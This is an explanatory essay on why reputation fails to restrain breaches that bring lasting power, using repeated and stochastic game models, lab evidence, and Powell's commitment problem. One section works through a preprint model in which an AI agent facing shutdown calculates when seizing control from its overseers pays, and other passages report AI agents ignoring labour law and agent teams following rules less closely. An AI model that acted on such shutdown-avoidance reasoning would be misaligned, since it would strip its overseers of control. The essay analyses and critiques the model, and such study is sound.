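# The limits of reputation as a restraint when one breach brings lasting power

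## How the prospect of future dealings restrains a breach

Reputation restrains an organization when the business it would lose by cheating is worth more than what it would gain. For example, a supplier might sell machine parts to one large customer and promise a high grade of steel. It could ship a cheaper grade once, charge the full price and keep the difference, but the customer would find out when the parts began to fail and would buy elsewhere from then on. The supplier therefore ships the promised steel, even if it fears no lawsuit and has no moral objection to cheating, because the next ten years of orders are worth more than the gain from one fraudulent shipment.

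The prospect of future dealings restrains breaches in much of commerce and some of politics. But some organizations could gain far more from a breach than a steel supplier could. A company might take control of its own regulator, or a government might rig an election it was expected to lose. After a breach like that, the injured parties may have nothing left to withhold. Whether the supplier's reasons for honesty still apply in such cases is a question for economics and political theory, and it now extends to AI systems, since people have begun to let them run businesses.

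The supplier faces what Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, calls a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep faith than if both cheat. In the one-sided version, only the seller is tempted to cheat. In Rasmusen's example, an honest sale gives each side 5, a seller who cheats gets 10 and leaves the buyer with −5, and both get 0 if the buyer stays away. If there is only one sale, the buyer expects to be cheated and stays away, so both miss the gain from an honest sale.

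Repeated sales can make the trade workable. Rasmusen recasts a model that Klein and Leffler published in 1981, in which buyers never go back to a firm that has once sold them low quality. The firm then weighs the one-time gain from cheating against all its later profits, and it stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost for those profits to outweigh the gain. In Rasmusen's version, the price must exceed the cost of the good item by at least the interest rate. If the customer in the steel case bargains the price down to cost, it therefore removes the supplier's reason to send good steel.

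### The restraint condition

A *breach* is one violation of an agreement, rule or expectation. Game theorists call it a defection or a deviation. Suppose an actor earns c per period while it cooperates. If it commits a breach, it gains an extra g once, on top of c. The others then stop cooperating with it, and it earns a *punishment payoff* of p per period. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the actor gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A patient actor has a δ near 1.

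Keeping faith forever is then worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ),

and a breach today is worth

c + g + δp + δ²p + … = c + g + δp/(1 − δ).

Keeping faith pays at least as well whenever

g ≤ δ(c − p)/(1 − δ).

This inequality is the *restraint condition*. The left side is what the actor can gain now from a breach, and the right side is the present value of what it stands to lose later.

Suppose the actor receives c = 10 in each period of cooperation and p = 4 in each period of punishment, with a discount factor of δ = 0.95. Punishment lowers the actor's payoff by 6 per period. The discounted sum of all future periods counts for 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as much as one period's payoff today, so the future loss from a breach is 114. If the breach adds 30 to the actor's usual payoff of 10 today, the actor gets 116 in total, compared with 200 from cooperating, and so keeps the agreement. If it adds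 150, the total is 236, and the actor cheats.

A more patient actor, with a δ above about 0.962, would resist even the gain of 150, because its future loss would be larger. This loss rises without limit as δ approaches 1, so for any one-time gain, however large, there is a δ at which the loss exceeds it. But a larger gain does not make the actor more patient, so at a δ of 0.95 the loss stays at 114 however tempting the breach becomes.

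The punishment payoff deserves as much attention as patience. If the supplier has plenty of other customers who never hear about the steel, losing this one might cut its earnings only from 10 to 9. The future loss is then 19, so a gain of 30 is worth taking, even though the supplier is as patient as before.

Rasmusen points out that a constant chance that the relationship ends works just like discounting, so δ reflects that chance as well as the supplier's patience. A supplier that weights next year at 0.97 and sees a 2 percent chance each year that the customer will close down has an effective δ of about 0.95. A last period that everyone knows about in advance weakens the restraint much more. The supplier will cheat in that period because it has no future orders to protect. The customer knows this and will punish it then anyway, so the supplier gains nothing by behaving well in the period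 before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first sale.

### What patience can sustain, and under what assumptions

The general result behind the arithmetic is the folk theorem, so called because nobody is sure who first proved it. In Friedman's much-used 1971 version, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). They do so by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after a breach. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Their punishments are harsher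 than Friedman's and end after a set number of periods. With three or more players, the result needs a further condition, which lets the group reward those who carry out the punishment.

The theorem shows only that sufficiently patient players can cooperate, and something else has to lead them to do so. The same players can also settle into permanent cheating, because a customer who expects bad steel won't pay for good steel, and a supplier whom nobody pays for good steel has no reason to send it. Rasmusen thinks it meaningless to announce that a particular behaviour arises in some equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, since nearly any behaviour can.

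The theorem also assumes that the others see the breach, but this assumption can be relaxed. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) proved a version for players who see only noisy signs of one another's conduct, provided that those signs let them tell one player's breach from another's.

The punishers must also remain able and willing to punish. A customer that drops its supplier has to find another, perhaps a more expensive one, and the supplier can apologize the next day and propose carrying on as before. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a threat which hurts both sides is implausible because, if both know that cooperation works, they will agree to resume it. In many games this limits how much cooperation the threat can support. Punishment remains credible when it leaves the punisher no worse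 off than before. For example, the supplier might have to deliver at a loss for a year before normal dealings resume, with the year starting again if it refuses, but this works only while the supplier still needs the customer.

Finally, the players must face the same game after the breach as before it. The values of c and p and the available moves stay the same, and only what everyone remembers changes.

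Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models, likewise stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on what people can observe and which punishments are feasible. A breach that changes who holds power can leave the first of the assumptions above intact, since everyone may see that a company has captured its regulator. But the breach removes the regulator's ability and will to punish, so the assumption that the old game resumes no longer holds. The gain may also continue from period to period, which the single g in the restraint condition does not allow for.

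### What people do in the laboratory

Economists cannot easily observe how patient a real firm is, or how likely it thinks its relationships are to last, so they have run laboratory experiments. Pairs of subjects play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a random draw determines whether they play another. The subjects know the probability of continuing, which serves as δ.

The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Its results show that subjects respond more to the prospect of future rounds as they gain experience. On its estimates for one typical set of payoffs, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 lifts first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a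 subject's first repeated game. By the fifteenth game, the estimates fall to 20 percent at the lower probability and rise to 81 percent at the higher one.

The restraint condition works fairly well as a minimum requirement for cooperation. In the first round of the fifteenth game, 17 percent of subjects cooperated where the condition failed and 53 percent where it held. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels wherever theory rules it out. They concluded that the condition is necessary for cooperation to arise as subjects gain experience.

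Meeting the restraint condition is clearly not enough to ensure cooperation, though. Some treatments that met it produced a great deal of cooperation and others almost none. Much of the difference seems to come from how badly a player fares when it cooperates and the other cheats, which the condition leaves out. In one treatment that loss was eight times what mutual cooperation was worth. A continuation probability of 0.5 would have met the condition there, but a player who thought there was an even chance of meeting a determined cheat would have needed 0.9 to make cooperation worthwhile. The actual probability was 0.75, and very few subjects cooperated. Across all the data, even where cooperation passed this stricter test, only 63 percent cooperated in the fifteenth game.

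These experiments tested the condition in favorable circumstances. The payoffs stayed fixed throughout each repeated game, and no subject could take away the partner's ability to retaliate by cheating once.

### Organizations that AI systems run

An *AI-run organization* is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions. Using AI is not enough to qualify. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) separates the AI-augmented firm, in which software improves recommendations or credit scores while people still decide on prices and merchandise, from an autonomous business that monitors its market and adjusts its tactics without constant human direction. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "AI Organizations" for teams of AI agents that have different roles and communicate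 in pursuit of a common goal. An AI-run organization may have a single agent in charge.

AI agents run a few small businesses. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs has let an agent named Luna run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026, including its banking, purchasing, prices and staff rota. After five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget remained, and Andon Labs had stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. The company also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Mona as competent at permits and hiring but hopeless at ordering, having bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

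Neither shop is likely to capture a regulator, but both show that reputation can restrain only an actor that remembers its own commitments. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written itself. An organization that forgets its commitments can break its word without ever weighing the gain against the loss.

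The underlying models respond to the prospect of future dealings, but unevenly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six language models through four social dilemmas. The models cheated throughout when the games were played once. Repetition brought cooperation, but it fell drastically when the co-players varied, and binding contracts and trusted mediators worked better. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, which is the motive that the restraint condition describes. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports earlier tournaments that varied the chance that the game would end after each round. When that chance rose from 10 to 25 percent, Google's Gemini became less forgiving, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving. At 75 percent, Gemini cheated unconditionally, which is the best strategy in theory. Those models are more than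 a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, two systems of the same generation moved in opposite directions, which is reason enough not to infer δ merely from the fact that a system is an AI.

An organization of models may not behave as a single model does. Shen and colleagues gave the same business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's rules of conduct less closely. Agents working on a narrow piece of the problem lost sight of the overall constraints, and when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped writing to them.

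A sanction deters an agent from doing harm only if it falls on that agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, which makes them harder to sanction than a steel supplier with a name, a factory and a bank account. They propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could be sued in its own name and would hold property, including the computing power its agents need. In terms of the restraint condition, the A-corp would give the agents that run it a c they can lose.

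## What changes when the gain from a breach lasts

The restraint condition fits a supplier that ships lower-grade steel than it promised, because the gain comes once and the customer can still buy elsewhere. Suppose instead that the supplier promises not to buy the only other mill in the region, then buys it. The customer knows the supplier broke its promise and would like to leave, but has no other mill to buy from. The supplier can charge more every year for as long as it owns both mills.

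A *lasting gain* is a payoff that continues in later periods because the breach changed who holds power. *Entrenchment* means that the breach has put the actor beyond ordinary punishment or removal.

An ordinary repeated game cannot represent a lasting change in who owns the second mill, but a *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, can. Each round has a *state*, such as "two independent mills" or "one owner", which determines what everyone can earn, and the players' actions influence the next state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, observe that when part of this process is irreversible, a single deviation can permanently change the payoffs available to the players.

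### Permanent entrenchment

An attempt at entrenchment can fail. The owner of the second mill may back out at the last moment, after the customer has heard about the offer and taken its business to that mill. Let s be the *success probability*, the chance that an attempted breach achieves entrenchment. After the attempt, the actor earns e per period if it succeeds and f per period if it fails. Suppose for now that both outcomes last forever and that the attempt brings no one-off gain.

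Keeping faith is worth c/(1 − δ), as before. The attempt is worth

s·e/(1 − δ) + (1 − s)·f/(1 − δ).

Every term is a constant stream that starts now and never stops, so every term carries the factor 1/(1 − δ), which cancels. The actor keeps faith only if

c ≥ s·e + (1 − s)·f.

With c = 10, e = 30 and f = 4, restraint fails once s exceeds 6/26, or about 0.23, so a one-in-four chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If failure means closure, so that f = 0, the threshold rises to one third. The threat of losing future earnings can't raise it further, because there are no more earnings to lose. If the prize doubles to e = 60, the threshold falls to about 0.11 with f = 4 and 0.17 with f = 0.

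When the gain from a breach lasts, the discount factor no longer affects which choice is better. At δ = 0.95, keeping faith is worth 200, a successful breach 600 and a failed one 80. At δ = 0.99, the figures are 1,000, 3,000 and 400, each five times as large. A more patient actor puts more value on both the business it might lose and the prize, in the same proportion. With a one-time gain, by contrast, enough patience always made keeping faith the better choice.

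Patience does change how much one-off gains and costs matter. A one-off gain of g adds (1 − δ)g to the right side of the condition, and a one-off cost of the same size subtracts that amount. Suppose the actor must pay a fine of 30 for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. At δ = 0.95 the fine raises the threshold for s from 0.23 to 0.29. At δ = 0.99 the threshold rises only to 0.24, because 30 is small compared with the value of a long future. Patience therefore weakens the deterrent effect of a fixed fine, although it strengthens the threat of lost business in the ordinary restraint condition.

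The calculation assumes that the actor judges a gamble by its average payoff. Managers who dread closure more than they would enjoy tripled earnings would want better odds than one in three. But they might accept worse odds if they would gain personally from success and could find other jobs after failure.

### Entrenchment that can end

Most powerful positions can be lost, for example if someone builds a third mill or a court orders the supplier to sell the second one. Let q be the *persistence* of entrenchment, the chance that an entrenched position survives from one period to the next. When the position is lost, the others punish the actor as they would after an ordinary breach, and the actor earns p = 4 per period from then on.

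Let W be the value of being entrenched at the start of a period. The actor earns e now. With probability q it is still entrenched next period and again holds something worth W. With probability 1 − q it falls, and holds a punishment stream worth p/(1 − δ). So

W = e + δ[qW + (1 − q)p/(1 − δ)],

and collecting the terms in W gives

W = [e + δ(1 − q)p/(1 − δ)]/(1 − δq).

At δ = 0.95 and q = 0.98, entrenchment lasts 50 periods on average and W is about 457, compared with 600 when entrenchment is permanent. Keeping faith is still worth 200 and failure 80, so the attempt is worthwhile if s exceeds 120/377, or about 0.32. At q = 0.8, entrenchment lasts five periods on average and W is about 188, less than the 200 from keeping faith, so the attempt is not worthwhile even if success is certain. At this discount factor, W exceeds 200 only when q is above about 0.82.

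The success probability above which an attempt pays depends on patience and persistence together:

| Persistence | δ = 0.80 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (permanent) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| q = 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| q = 0.80 | 0.42 | never pays | never pays |

Patience has no effect in the first row and a large effect in the other two. Compared with the punishment payoff of 4, entrenchment brings 26 more per period while it lasts, for a discounted total of 26/(1 − δq). However patient the actor is, this total stays below 26/(1 − q), which is 1,300 at q = 0.98 and 130 at q = 0.8. Cooperation brings 6 more than punishment per period and never ends, so its total is 6/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A patient enough actor will therefore prefer cooperation if entrenchment decays. At q = 0.98, this requires a δ above about 0.994 if success is certain.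 If entrenchment is permanent, its total also grows without limit and remains larger than that of cooperation.

This result depends heavily on whether the others are willing to punish an old offence. After 50 periods of paying whatever the owner of both mills asked, a customer who gets a choice again may just want good steel at a fair price, and Farrell and Maskin's argument about renegotiation is a reason to expect the two to reach an agreement. If the actor goes back to earning 10 once its entrenchment ends, W at q = 0.8 rises from 188 to about 283. An attempt that is certain to succeed then always pays, since the actor earns 30 for a while and 10 afterwards. Only the risk of failure restrains it, and at δ = 0.95 the attempt pays once s exceeds about 0.59.

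### When keeping faith is the less secure position

So far, an actor that kept its word could count on earning 10 per period for as long as it liked. An AI system that people can switch off can't count on that. The preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an advanced AI agent that earns the same amount in every period it operates. If it complies with its human overseers, there is a fixed chance each period that they shut it down for good. If it takes control from them, it suffers a one-time loss, but nobody can ever shut it down.

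Write h for the chance of shutdown and k for the cost of the takeover. A compliant agent survives each period with probability 1 − h, so compliance is worth

c + δ(1 − h)c + δ²(1 − h)²c + … = c/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

A takeover earns nothing in the period when it happens and c in every later period, so it is worth

δc/(1 − δ) − k.

In Saklakov's main example, the agent earns c = 1 per period, has a discount factor of δ = 0.99 and faces a shutdown risk of h = 0.01 per period. Compliance is worth 50.25 and a costless takeover 99, so the agent gains from a takeover that costs less than 48.75, or almost 49 periods of earnings. A costless takeover is better than compliance whenever δ exceeds (1 − √h)/(1 − h), which is about 0.91 when h = 0.01. A less patient agent, with δ = 0.9 and a 10 percent shutdown risk, gains only if the takeover costs less than 3.74.

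In this model the agent earns no more per period after the takeover than before it, so the entire gain comes from security. The honest position decays and the seized one lasts, the reverse of the case of the supplier with two mills, so a more patient agent has more reason to breach. As δ approaches 1, the value of compliance levels off at c/h, or 100 periods of earnings in the example, while the value of a takeover keeps growing. If the seized position also had a 1 percent chance of ending in each period, a free takeover would be worth 49.75, slightly less than compliance.

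Saklakov explicitly assumes that a takeover always succeeds, because the agent in the model is powerful enough to overcome any human resistance. That assumption removes most of what would deter an actual system. If the takeover instead succeeds with probability s, and the overseers shut the agent down at once when it fails, then in the main example the agent gains from a takeover only if s exceeds 50.25/99, or about 0.51, even when the takeover involves no other loss. An agent with a two-in-five chance would comply. But the risk of failure deters a more patient agent less, because the required probability falls as patience grows. At δ = 0.999, with the same shutdown risk, it is about 0.09.

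The model's treatment of shutdown matters even more. The overseers shut down a compliant agent as readily as any other, so the agent can't lower the risk by behaving well, whereas in the ordinary restraint condition, punishment follows a breach. If the overseers shut down only agents that misbehave, a compliant agent's shutdown risk h is 0, and a takeover leaves it worse off by one period's earnings plus the takeover cost. Saklakov concludes that an agent without built-in regard for human interests will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove the off-switch, but the paper's table includes agents that do better by complying, such as one with δ = 0.9, a 10 percent shutdown risk and a takeover cost of 5.

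Saklakov also considers how the overseers respond. If they know that the agent would gain from a takeover, they do best to shut it down first. But a higher risk of shutdown makes a takeover more attractive to the agent. In the main example, when that risk rises from 1 to 2 percent, the loss the agent would accept to take over rises from 48.75 to about 65. Whether the two sides could bargain instead is a separate problem.

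### Why the folk theorem excludes lock-in

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to games whose state changes, but the theorem's conditions rule out the case of the supplier with two mills. Renault and Ziliotto (2014) list these conditions in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. Neither the payoffs that the players can reach in the long run nor any player's minmax payoff may depend on the starting state. The set of reachable payoffs must also have full dimension, which roughly means that the players' interests are distinct enough for the others to punish any one of them separately.

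Permanent entrenchment violates the condition on minmax payoffs. Before the breach, the others can hold the actor to 4 per period. After a successful breach, it can guarantee itself 30 whatever they do. Deterring the breach would require holding the actor below the 10 it earned by cooperating, which the others can no longer do.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto use a related condition, *irreducibility*, which requires that no single player can prevent the others from eventually moving the game from any state to any other. The others can then ensure that today's state has little effect on the distant future. Irreducibility rules out *absorbing* states, which the game never leaves once it enters them. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that any one-shot game can be viewed as the first round of a stochastic game with an absorbing state. A supplier that can entrench itself in the first round may therefore have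 no more reason to keep its promises than one that expects to make only one sale.

When a position wears off, very patient players care little about who holds it now. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes*, which studies games outside Dutta's conditions, explains that this is because the discounted time until the state changes shrinks to zero. The same thing happens in the lower rows of the table above. But this result describes the limit as δ approaches 1, and an organization with a δ of 0.95 may be far from that limit when a position lasts 50 periods.

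Without such conditions, more patience does not necessarily make cooperation steadily easier. Renault and Ziliotto construct a game in which first one player and then the other can stop play. A player who stops gets 1/2 per period forever, and the other gets nothing. If neither stops, they reach a stage with 1 per period to share. The first player receives all of it until they switch, and the second receives all of it from then on. Each gave up 1/2 per period to get there, so each must receive a discounted average of at least 1/2, which means exactly 1/2 because the total is 1. This is possible only if the discount factor δ satisfies δᴺ = 1/2 for some whole number N of rounds before the switch.

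At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, no whole number of rounds before the switch works, so the first player stops at once. At a δ of about 0.9517, a switch after 14 rounds works, and the two can share. At a slightly higher δ they can't, and the pattern keeps alternating as δ approaches 1. The example is delicate, and a device that sent the players suitable signals during play would remove the effect. Still, it shows that when moves are irreversible, a more patient player isn't necessarily a safer partner.

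### Reputation when play can end for good

In another branch of the theory, unlike in the models so far, others are unsure what the actor wants. A long-lived player, such as a firm, deals with a series of short-lived ones, such as customers who each buy once. The customers think there is some chance that the firm is a committed type, which always behaves honestly. An opportunistic firm can imitate that type until customers expect honesty. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1989 that a patient enough player can secure roughly what it would earn if everyone knew it was committed. Economists call this its Stackelberg payoff.

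Imitation takes time, which the firm may not have. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which the players' actions determine the chance that the game ends permanently, after which the long-lived player earns nothing. There is always some risk of this, so even a player who doesn't discount the future at all can't count on the game lasting long.

Luo's first result, for a player whose motives everyone knows, gives the condition under which the threat of future losses can sustain the committed action. Let x be the chance of surviving the current round, v the payoff in that round if the player survives, and V the value of what follows. With subscript K for keeping faith and B for a breach, the condition amounts to

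x_K(v_K + V_K) ≥ x_B(v_B + V_B).

Keeping faith must be worth more to the player than a breach, counting both how good its future would be after each choice and its chance of surviving to reach that future. If this condition fails, the player's best equilibrium payoff stays below its Stackelberg payoff, which is the most it could get by committing to a strategy in advance, even if it doesn't discount future payoffs.

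When the short-lived players are unsure of the long-lived player's type, Luo finds that reputation leads the long-lived player to take the committed action in every round and earn its full Stackelberg payoff if two conditions hold. First, the inequality must hold strictly for every reply the short-lived players might sensibly make. Second, the short-lived players must act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the long-lived player's type, which makes the equilibrium a *Markov* equilibrium. Under some regularity assumptions, the inequality is also necessary.

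Without the restriction on beliefs, Luo constructs equilibria in which the short-lived players reward the long-lived player later for revealing now that it is an opportunist, even though the revelation will probably end the game. The long-lived player's payoff can then come arbitrarily close to zero, however valuable a good reputation would have been.

Luo applies the results to an incumbent shop that faces one possible competitor after another. In each round it survives, the shop earns 2 if the competitor stays out, 1 if it lets the competitor in, and 0 if it fights. If the shop survives a round without entry with probability 0.9, a reputation that keeps competitors out is worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18 in expected earnings. If it survives a fight with probability 0.1, fighting to gain that reputation is worth 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. If it always lets competitors in and survives each such round with probability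 x, its expected earnings are x/(1 − x). Fighting is therefore better when x is below about 0.64. So the shop may fight for its reputation even when fighting is much more likely to ruin the shop than letting the competitor in.

A second application concerns a government that threatens to punish failed rebels. The threat helps the government only if it is likely to survive to carry it out. Luo considers the limiting case in which the government's strength hardly varies and rebels can judge it almost exactly. If rebels would lose as much from punishment as they would gain from success, the government survives nearly every round when it can on average withstand a revolt by somewhat more than half the population, and almost certainly falls in the first round when it can withstand somewhat less than half.

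In Luo's model, the long-lived player always gets nothing after exit, so fear of exit can support good conduct. An entrenched actor also leaves the old game, but it still receives a payoff afterward. That payoff would add to the breach side of the inequality, and a breach could become attractive because it ends the game.

### How people behave when their choices change the game

Laboratory evidence bears on one part of this theory, whether people consider how their choices change the game they will play later. In *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, Vespa and Wilson (2019) had pairs of subjects play a prisoner's dilemma with a low-paying and a high-paying state. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. In one version, both players had to cooperate to reach the high state, and the game returned to the low state only if both cheated. In a second,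 the state was drawn at random in each round after the first. In a third, the state stayed fixed.

The experimenters then made cheating in the high state more tempting by raising the cheat's payoff by $0.50 and cutting the victim's by the same amount. Cooperation fell sharply when the state was fixed or picked by chance, but hardly changed when the subjects' own choices determined the state. In theory, sustained cooperation in both states remained possible only when the subjects' choices determined the state, so they responded much as the theory predicts.

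When the state was fixed, subjects who had played the more tempting high-paying game came to cooperate less in the low-paying game too, even though the low-paying game was the same before and after the change. When chance moved the game between states, pairs that had cooperated in the low-paying state often cheated in the high-paying one and kept cheating after they returned to the low-paying state.

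*Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, an earlier working paper by Vespa and Wilson (2017), gives some reason to doubt that people satisfy Luo's restriction on beliefs. It compares eight versions of such games. In the basic version, most subjects conditioned their choices on their partner's past choices, and only about a fifth of the sequences of choices fitted the Markov prediction, under which players respond to the current state alone. The comparison with Luo is loose, since Luo's Markov players respond to beliefs about a long-lived opponent's type. Vespa and Wilson also note that behaviour has come closer to the Markov prediction in experiments with many more states.

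In the basic games of both papers, the lasting gain came from cooperating, and it took both players to move the game up or down. No subject could reach the high state alone or keep a partner out of it. People who look ahead to a better state they can reach by cooperating would presumably also notice one they could reach by cheating, but these experiments included no such state.

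## Why a better offer may fail to prevent the breach

A breach that brings lasting power usually also destroys something of value. Once the supplier owns both mills, it charges more and the customer buys less steel, so the supplier gains less than the customer loses. The customer should therefore be able to pay the supplier more than it would gain from the second mill, in return for leaving that mill alone. Coups and wars raise the same puzzle, since the fighting ruins part of what the winner takes. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, asks why the two sides don't agree on a division that leaves both better off.

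A common explanation for failed bargaining is that one side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Powell shows that bargaining can also fail when both sides know everything relevant, because of a *commitment problem*: both would gain from an agreement, but one of them can't bind itself to keep its part later.

In the steel case, suppose the trade yields 40 a year for the two sides to share. With two independent mills, the supplier earns 10 and the customer 30. If the supplier buys the second mill, it earns 30, the customer gets 5, and 5 is lost. Both would prefer a deal in which the supplier doesn't buy the second mill and earns 31, while the customer gets 9.

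If the second mill stays for sale indefinitely, the deal can last, because the supplier will buy the mill as soon as the customer stops paying. But suppose another firm will buy it next year if the supplier doesn't. From then on, the customer can take its business elsewhere and has no reason to let the supplier earn more than 10 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, the purchase is worth 600 to the supplier. The customer can credibly offer at most the whole 40 this year and 10 a year afterwards, which is worth 230. A large loan would not help much, since the supplier could take the money and buy the mill anyway.

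A court could solve this problem by holding both sides to a long contract. But no court can make a government keep its promises to rebels it has since crushed, and a company that controls its regulator may also have little to fear from the courts.

### Powell's condition

Powell states the problem for a stochastic game with two actors, i and j. The present state is k and the next one is n. No efficient agreement can survive if, at some point along every path that wastes nothing,

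Mⱼ(k) + δEₖ[Mᵢ(n)] > Bₖ.

Mⱼ(k) is actor j's minmax payoff over all remaining play, which is what j can secure now whatever i does. Eₖ[Mᵢ(n)] is what i can secure from the next period on, averaged over the possible next states, and δ discounts it by one period. Bₖ is the most that the two can earn together from now on. This form of the condition assumes that each actor's payoffs along an efficient path are zero or more. If the inequality holds, j's payoff and i's discounted payoff add up to more than Bₖ, so under any agreement at least one actor does better by breaking it.

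When the second mill is about to go to another firm, the supplier can lock in 600 now, and the customer can lock in 600 next year, which is worth 570 today. These claims total 1,170, but the whole trade is worth only 800, so no deal can satisfy both. If the mill stays for sale, the customer can count on only 5 a year from next year on, which is worth 95 today. The claims then total 695, which leaves room for a deal, though the two may still fail to reach one.

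The condition can never hold in an ordinary repeated game, where the future looks the same from every period and each actor can therefore lock in as much next period as it can now. The total B must be at least Mᵢ + Mⱼ, because no actor accepts less than it can guarantee itself. Discounting can only reduce Mᵢ, so Mⱼ + δMᵢ can't exceed B.

Powell also rearranges the condition to compare the growth in one actor's power with the bargaining surplus, which is what the two would save by not fighting. In the steel case, buying the mill wastes 5 a year, or 100 in present value. If the supplier lets the chance pass, the amount the customer can lock in rises from 100 to 570. That rise of 470 is far larger than the 100 saved by not buying the mill, so the saving can't pay for a deal.

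### A rival that is growing stronger

The same reasoning can lead a state to start a war. Powell uses a model from his 1999 book, in which a declining state and a rising one share a territory that yields 1 per period. If they fight, the winner takes the territory for good. The rising state would win with probability p now and p + Δ next period. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by d and the rising state's by r in every later period, as if the war had permanently damaged what each was fighting for.

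The declining state can lock in (1 − p − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting now. If it waits, the rising state can lock in (p + Δ − r)/(1 − δ) next period. The territory is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Putting these into Powell's condition and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

If δ = 0.98, p = 0.3 and d = r = 0.05, the right side is 0.006 + 0.05 + 0.049 = 0.105, so the declining state attacks if power shifts by more than about 0.107 per period. If the shift is 0.15, war now is worth 32.5 to the declining state. Peace would be worth only 30.4, even if the rising state offered the whole territory for one period and, after that, everything beyond what it could win by fighting. The rising state would promise more to avoid the war, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

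Patience makes this war more likely, because a patient declining state cares more about the long future in which it will be weak. At δ = 0.9, the declining state tolerates a shift of up to about 0.139. As δ approaches 1, that limit falls to 0.10, which equals the combined cost of fighting.

Powell notes that Fearon described the same commitment problem in 1995 and later used it to explain long civil wars. In Fearon's model, a government that is usually strong sometimes becomes weak for a while. It would like to buy off the rebels with a share of regional control, but it can't give them enough in a single period, and it will probably be strong again in the next. The rebels therefore fight while the government is weak. Fearon doubted that misjudgment could explain a war that looks the same year after year, because by then both sides would have a good idea of each other's strength.

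Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups, which Powell also discusses, has the same structure. During an economic crisis, a rich elite has little to lose from a coup. The poor majority in power could prevent the coup by keeping taxes low for years, but the threat will end with the crisis, and the majority will then raise taxes again. The elite expects this and seizes power during the crisis.

Powell is cautious about how often real wars start this way. In the 1999 book he suggested that the shifts in military power caused by unequal economic growth are too small to cause war through this mechanism, although he found it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. In the example above, the rising state's chance of victory would have to rise from 30 to about 41 percent in one period. He also notes that these models assume rapid shifts without explaining them, and that a formal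 result can't show that the mechanism was at work in any actual case.

Slow economic growth is only one source of such shifts in power. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces three kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts: preventive wars, attacks by states that gain from striking first, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. A breach that entrenches the actor who commits it resembles the third kind, because an actor that concedes something today, such as control of a regulator, also weakens its position in the next negotiation.

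### A weak party that is briefly in office

Powell thinks the direct evidence for the mechanism is strongest in legislatures, where power can change hands overnight. He draws on de Figueiredo's model of two parties, A and B. In each period, A governs with probability γ and B otherwise. A party earns 1 when only its own policy is in force, β when both parties' policies are, and 0 when only its rival's is. Whoever governs can repeal the other's policy. A party that takes office for the first time can also *insulate* its policy, for example by handing it to an agency whose procedures are subject to judicial review. Its rival can then never repeal it, but the policy is harder to adapt and keeps only a fraction α of its value.

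Both parties might do better by leaving each other's policies alone. But suppose that A governs only one period in five. If the parties repeal each other's policies at every chance, a patient B still averages a payoff of about 0.8 per period, so it will tolerate A's policy only if mutual tolerance is worth more than that. A can't threaten much, because it can punish B only by repealing B's policy during its own rare terms in office. A therefore has good reason to insulate its policy from repeal when it takes office.

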